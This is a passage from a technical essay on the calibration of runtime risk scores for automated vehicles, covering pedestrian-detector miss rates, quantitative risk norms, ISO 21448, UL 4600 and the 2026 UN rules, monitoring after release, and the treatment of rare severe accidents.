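|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 |

The estimates use Laplace's rule, as ReSonAte did for its barrier estimates, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6/24. A risk score that applied the overall miss rate of 35% in fog at dawn would use less than half the 77% observed in those conditions. Miss rates do not translate directly into collision rates, because a car takes many successive images of a pedestrian and may need to detect the pedestrian in only some of them.

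Herd and colleagues use the fog result as an example of a situation that needs more testing, but it already shows that the detector is almost certainly worse in fog than overall. The 95% interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, which is too wide to show how much worse. The main doubt is whether the 22 cases are independent, since several people may appear in the same image.

Splitting the data also creates a source of error, because the vehicle's estimate of which situation it is in may be uncertain or wrong. If the vehicle assigns an 80% probability to rain, the framework adds 0.8 of each observed failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of putting clear-daytime cases in the wrong group and concluded that it mainly blurs the differences between situations. The effect can be worse for rare situations. If only 1% of the clear-daytime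 cases went into the fog group, about 42 easy cases would join the 22 hard ones. The estimated detection rate would double to about 0.51, moving further from the true rate, while the framework's measure of uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

*CUBICS* estimates the reliability of individual components, and Herd and colleagues leave combining those estimates to future work. The framework can therefore show where a risk score has weak inputs, but not whether the score is calibrated.

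### Quantitative risk norms

A cost calculation puts a price on injuries, which many engineers and regulators would prefer to avoid. A quantitative risk norm instead sets the highest acceptable frequency for each severity of accident. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, give an example for pedestrians that draws on Swedish injury statistics. The last column applies to urban roads at 50 km/h, where they assume that a pedestrian appears in the road once every 1,000 hours:

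| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts | Largest allowed share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million |

The allowed share of encounters that end in an impact is the time between encounters divided by the time between permitted impacts. On urban roads at 30 km/h, where Krook and colleagues assume an encounter every 100 hours, every share is ten times smaller. On motorways at 100 km/h, they assume an encounter every 10 million hours, so the car is allowed to hit a pedestrian at more than 40 km/h in 1 encounter in 100. In an earlier version of the method, engineers simulated how well a car could brake from each speed and allowed only the speeds at which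 it met the norm.

A norm replaces the cost-based threshold but does not make the risk estimate more accurate. If pedestrians appear every 10 hours near a school and the calculation assumes they appear every 1,000 hours, the car will hit them 100 times as often as predicted. Testing the estimate directly is feasible only for the mildest impacts, if at all. At the permitted frequency, observing 78 impacts below 10 km/h would take 7.8 million hours of driving, and observing 78 impacts above 40 km/h would take 78 billion hours.

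In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues have the car calculate the probability of each type of accident as it drives, then adjust its speed and planned emergency braking until those probabilities meet the norm. In their case study, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows close behind. Braking hard protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision, so the car has to plan gentler braking and drive more slowly from the start. A risk score that ignored traffic behind the car would miss this trade-off.

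### Standards and regulations in 2026

Current safety rules rely mainly on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They generally require manufacturers to compare their claims with experience on the road, but they do not set a numerical limit for the calibration of a runtime risk score.

ISO 21448 comes close to requiring a calibration check, but for an estimate of the whole system's average risk rather than for a runtime score. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, turns it into validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain type of failure, and keeps monitoring the system after release. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this monitoring includes the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release.

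The vocabulary of ISO 21448 makes even this comparison difficult. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that several of the standard's central definitions depend on "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines. The standard defines an "acceptance criterion" in terms of harm to people but also uses that term for criteria about hazards and the vehicle's behaviour. An O/E ratio needs one outcome, and unnecessary braking, collisions and injuries would give three different ratios. The definition of harm that the standard adopts excludes property damage, so a score calibrated against all collisions would not measure risk in the standard's sense. The ambiguity has legal consequences, because a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German rules accept compliance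 with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Breaching a threshold casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. A developer could make O/E near the stopping threshold one of these indicators, but would have to choose the indicator's threshold because the standard doesn't set one.

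A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggested about as much real-world test driving for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for current driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that if developers calculated the test distance for more automated systems the same way as for driver assistance, it would be too long to drive.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, and must monitor and report performance after release. The rules come in two versions for two international agreements. The version that governs vehicle approvals cannot take effect before late January 2027, because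 a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. For the other version, each country decides how much to adopt. The law firm Sidley, which analyzed the January draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

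The draft that Sidley analysed contained no quantitative performance requirements. For example, it stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". It required manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events and use the findings to update their list of hazards. Manufacturers could use the same data to test their risk scores, but these requirements do not oblige them to.

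Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) point out in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that someone still has to turn phrases such as "unreasonable risk" into numbers. They distinguish specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, from general ones, such as avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions. A specific requirement usually comes with a measurement and a reference value, so a test can give a clear pass or fail. A limit on O/E could be a specific requirement, but regulators would first have to agree on the outcome and the response policy.

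Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that draft guidance to the UN rules includes reporting templates that define which occurrences are critical. Common definitions like these would help anyone comparing risk scores across manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group has left the practical details of monitoring for later amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

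### Monitoring after release

A well-tested score can become inaccurate after release. Van Calster and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of medical risk models because patients and treatments change. Fertility clinics, for example, began to transfer fewer embryos and freeze more, which may have changed how well older models predict success. For a vehicle, similar changes could include a new camera, a software update or a move to a city with more cyclists.

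Counting collisions is a slow way to detect that a score has begun to underestimate risk. If the true collision rate doubles while the score stays the same, about 20 collisions will have occurred by the time the predictions add up to 10. A rule that raises an alarm at 19 or more collisions has a 62% chance of detecting the change at that point, and less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. Waiting until the predictions add up to 20, with the alarm at 32, raises the chance of detection to about 91%, but by then about 40 collisions will have occurred. Checking every week would also make false alarms more likely than calculated here, unless the rule accounts for the repeated checks.

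Logs of the steps that lead to a collision give earlier signs of a wrong score than collisions do. If a score like ReSonAte's is based on the driving network handling 72% of threats, and it handles only 55% in the logs, the operator has learned of the problem from near misses. Operators can also track the share of driving time at each score. If the share at high scores drops suddenly after an update, the car may be safer, or it may have stopped detecting something.

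When a score becomes unreliable, the fallback should take effect without waiting for an explanation. It could be a fixed lower speed, a ban on driving in fog, or human supervision. Replacing the score with zero or the fleet average would be a mistake, because both are also risk estimates and no evidence supports them in the new conditions. The fallback needs testing without the score, because a whole fleet that stops at once when its monitoring fails could block junctions and emergency vehicles.

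### Rare and severe events

Some engineers would keep runtime probabilities out of decisions about rare, severe accidents. Herd and colleagues consider complete statistical evidence for a whole driving system arguably infeasible and prone to modelling errors. They note that safety cases in industry combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

A small calculation shows why modelling errors matter so much here. Suppose a car computes a risk of one fatal collision per billion hours. Civil aviation sets a limit of this size for catastrophic failures, as Putze and colleagues mention. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model has overlooked something and the true rate is one per 100,000 hours, the average risk is

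0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or 11 times the computed value. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which the score does not include. No feasible amount of driving would settle whether the chance of an oversight is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Defenders of runtime scores can reply that a vehicle rarely needs to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a hundred million. In the road example, it had to recognise moments when the risk exceeded 1 in 5,700, and a score that separates those moments from ordinary driving is useful even without finer precision. A vehicle that follows a fixed speed limit instead of a score also has some risk of a fatal collision, and the evidence about the size of that risk is no better.

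Engineers can also avoid relying on one tiny probability. Krook and colleagues first prove that a model of the car never hits a pedestrian as long as certain assumptions hold, such as the brakes slowing the car at least as hard as the planning software requests. They then set a maximum failure rate for each assumption so that the total stays within the risk norm. Adding the failure rates gives an upper limit on the combined rate even if the failures are related, which multiplying them would not. Engineers can test each component separately, often without putting the whole car in traffic. However, the proof covers only the dangers in the model, so any danger left out of the model remains a problem here as well.

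The objection is strongest when a very low score would let a vehicle do something it otherwise could not, such as drive faster past a school. The evidence for that decision would have to come from the range where collisions are rarest and modelling errors matter most. The objection is much weaker when a high score makes a vehicle slow down, because high scores predict more frequent events, developers can test them in simulation, and a mistake usually causes only a delay. A developer can reasonably let high scores slow a vehicle years before letting low scores lift restrictions on it.
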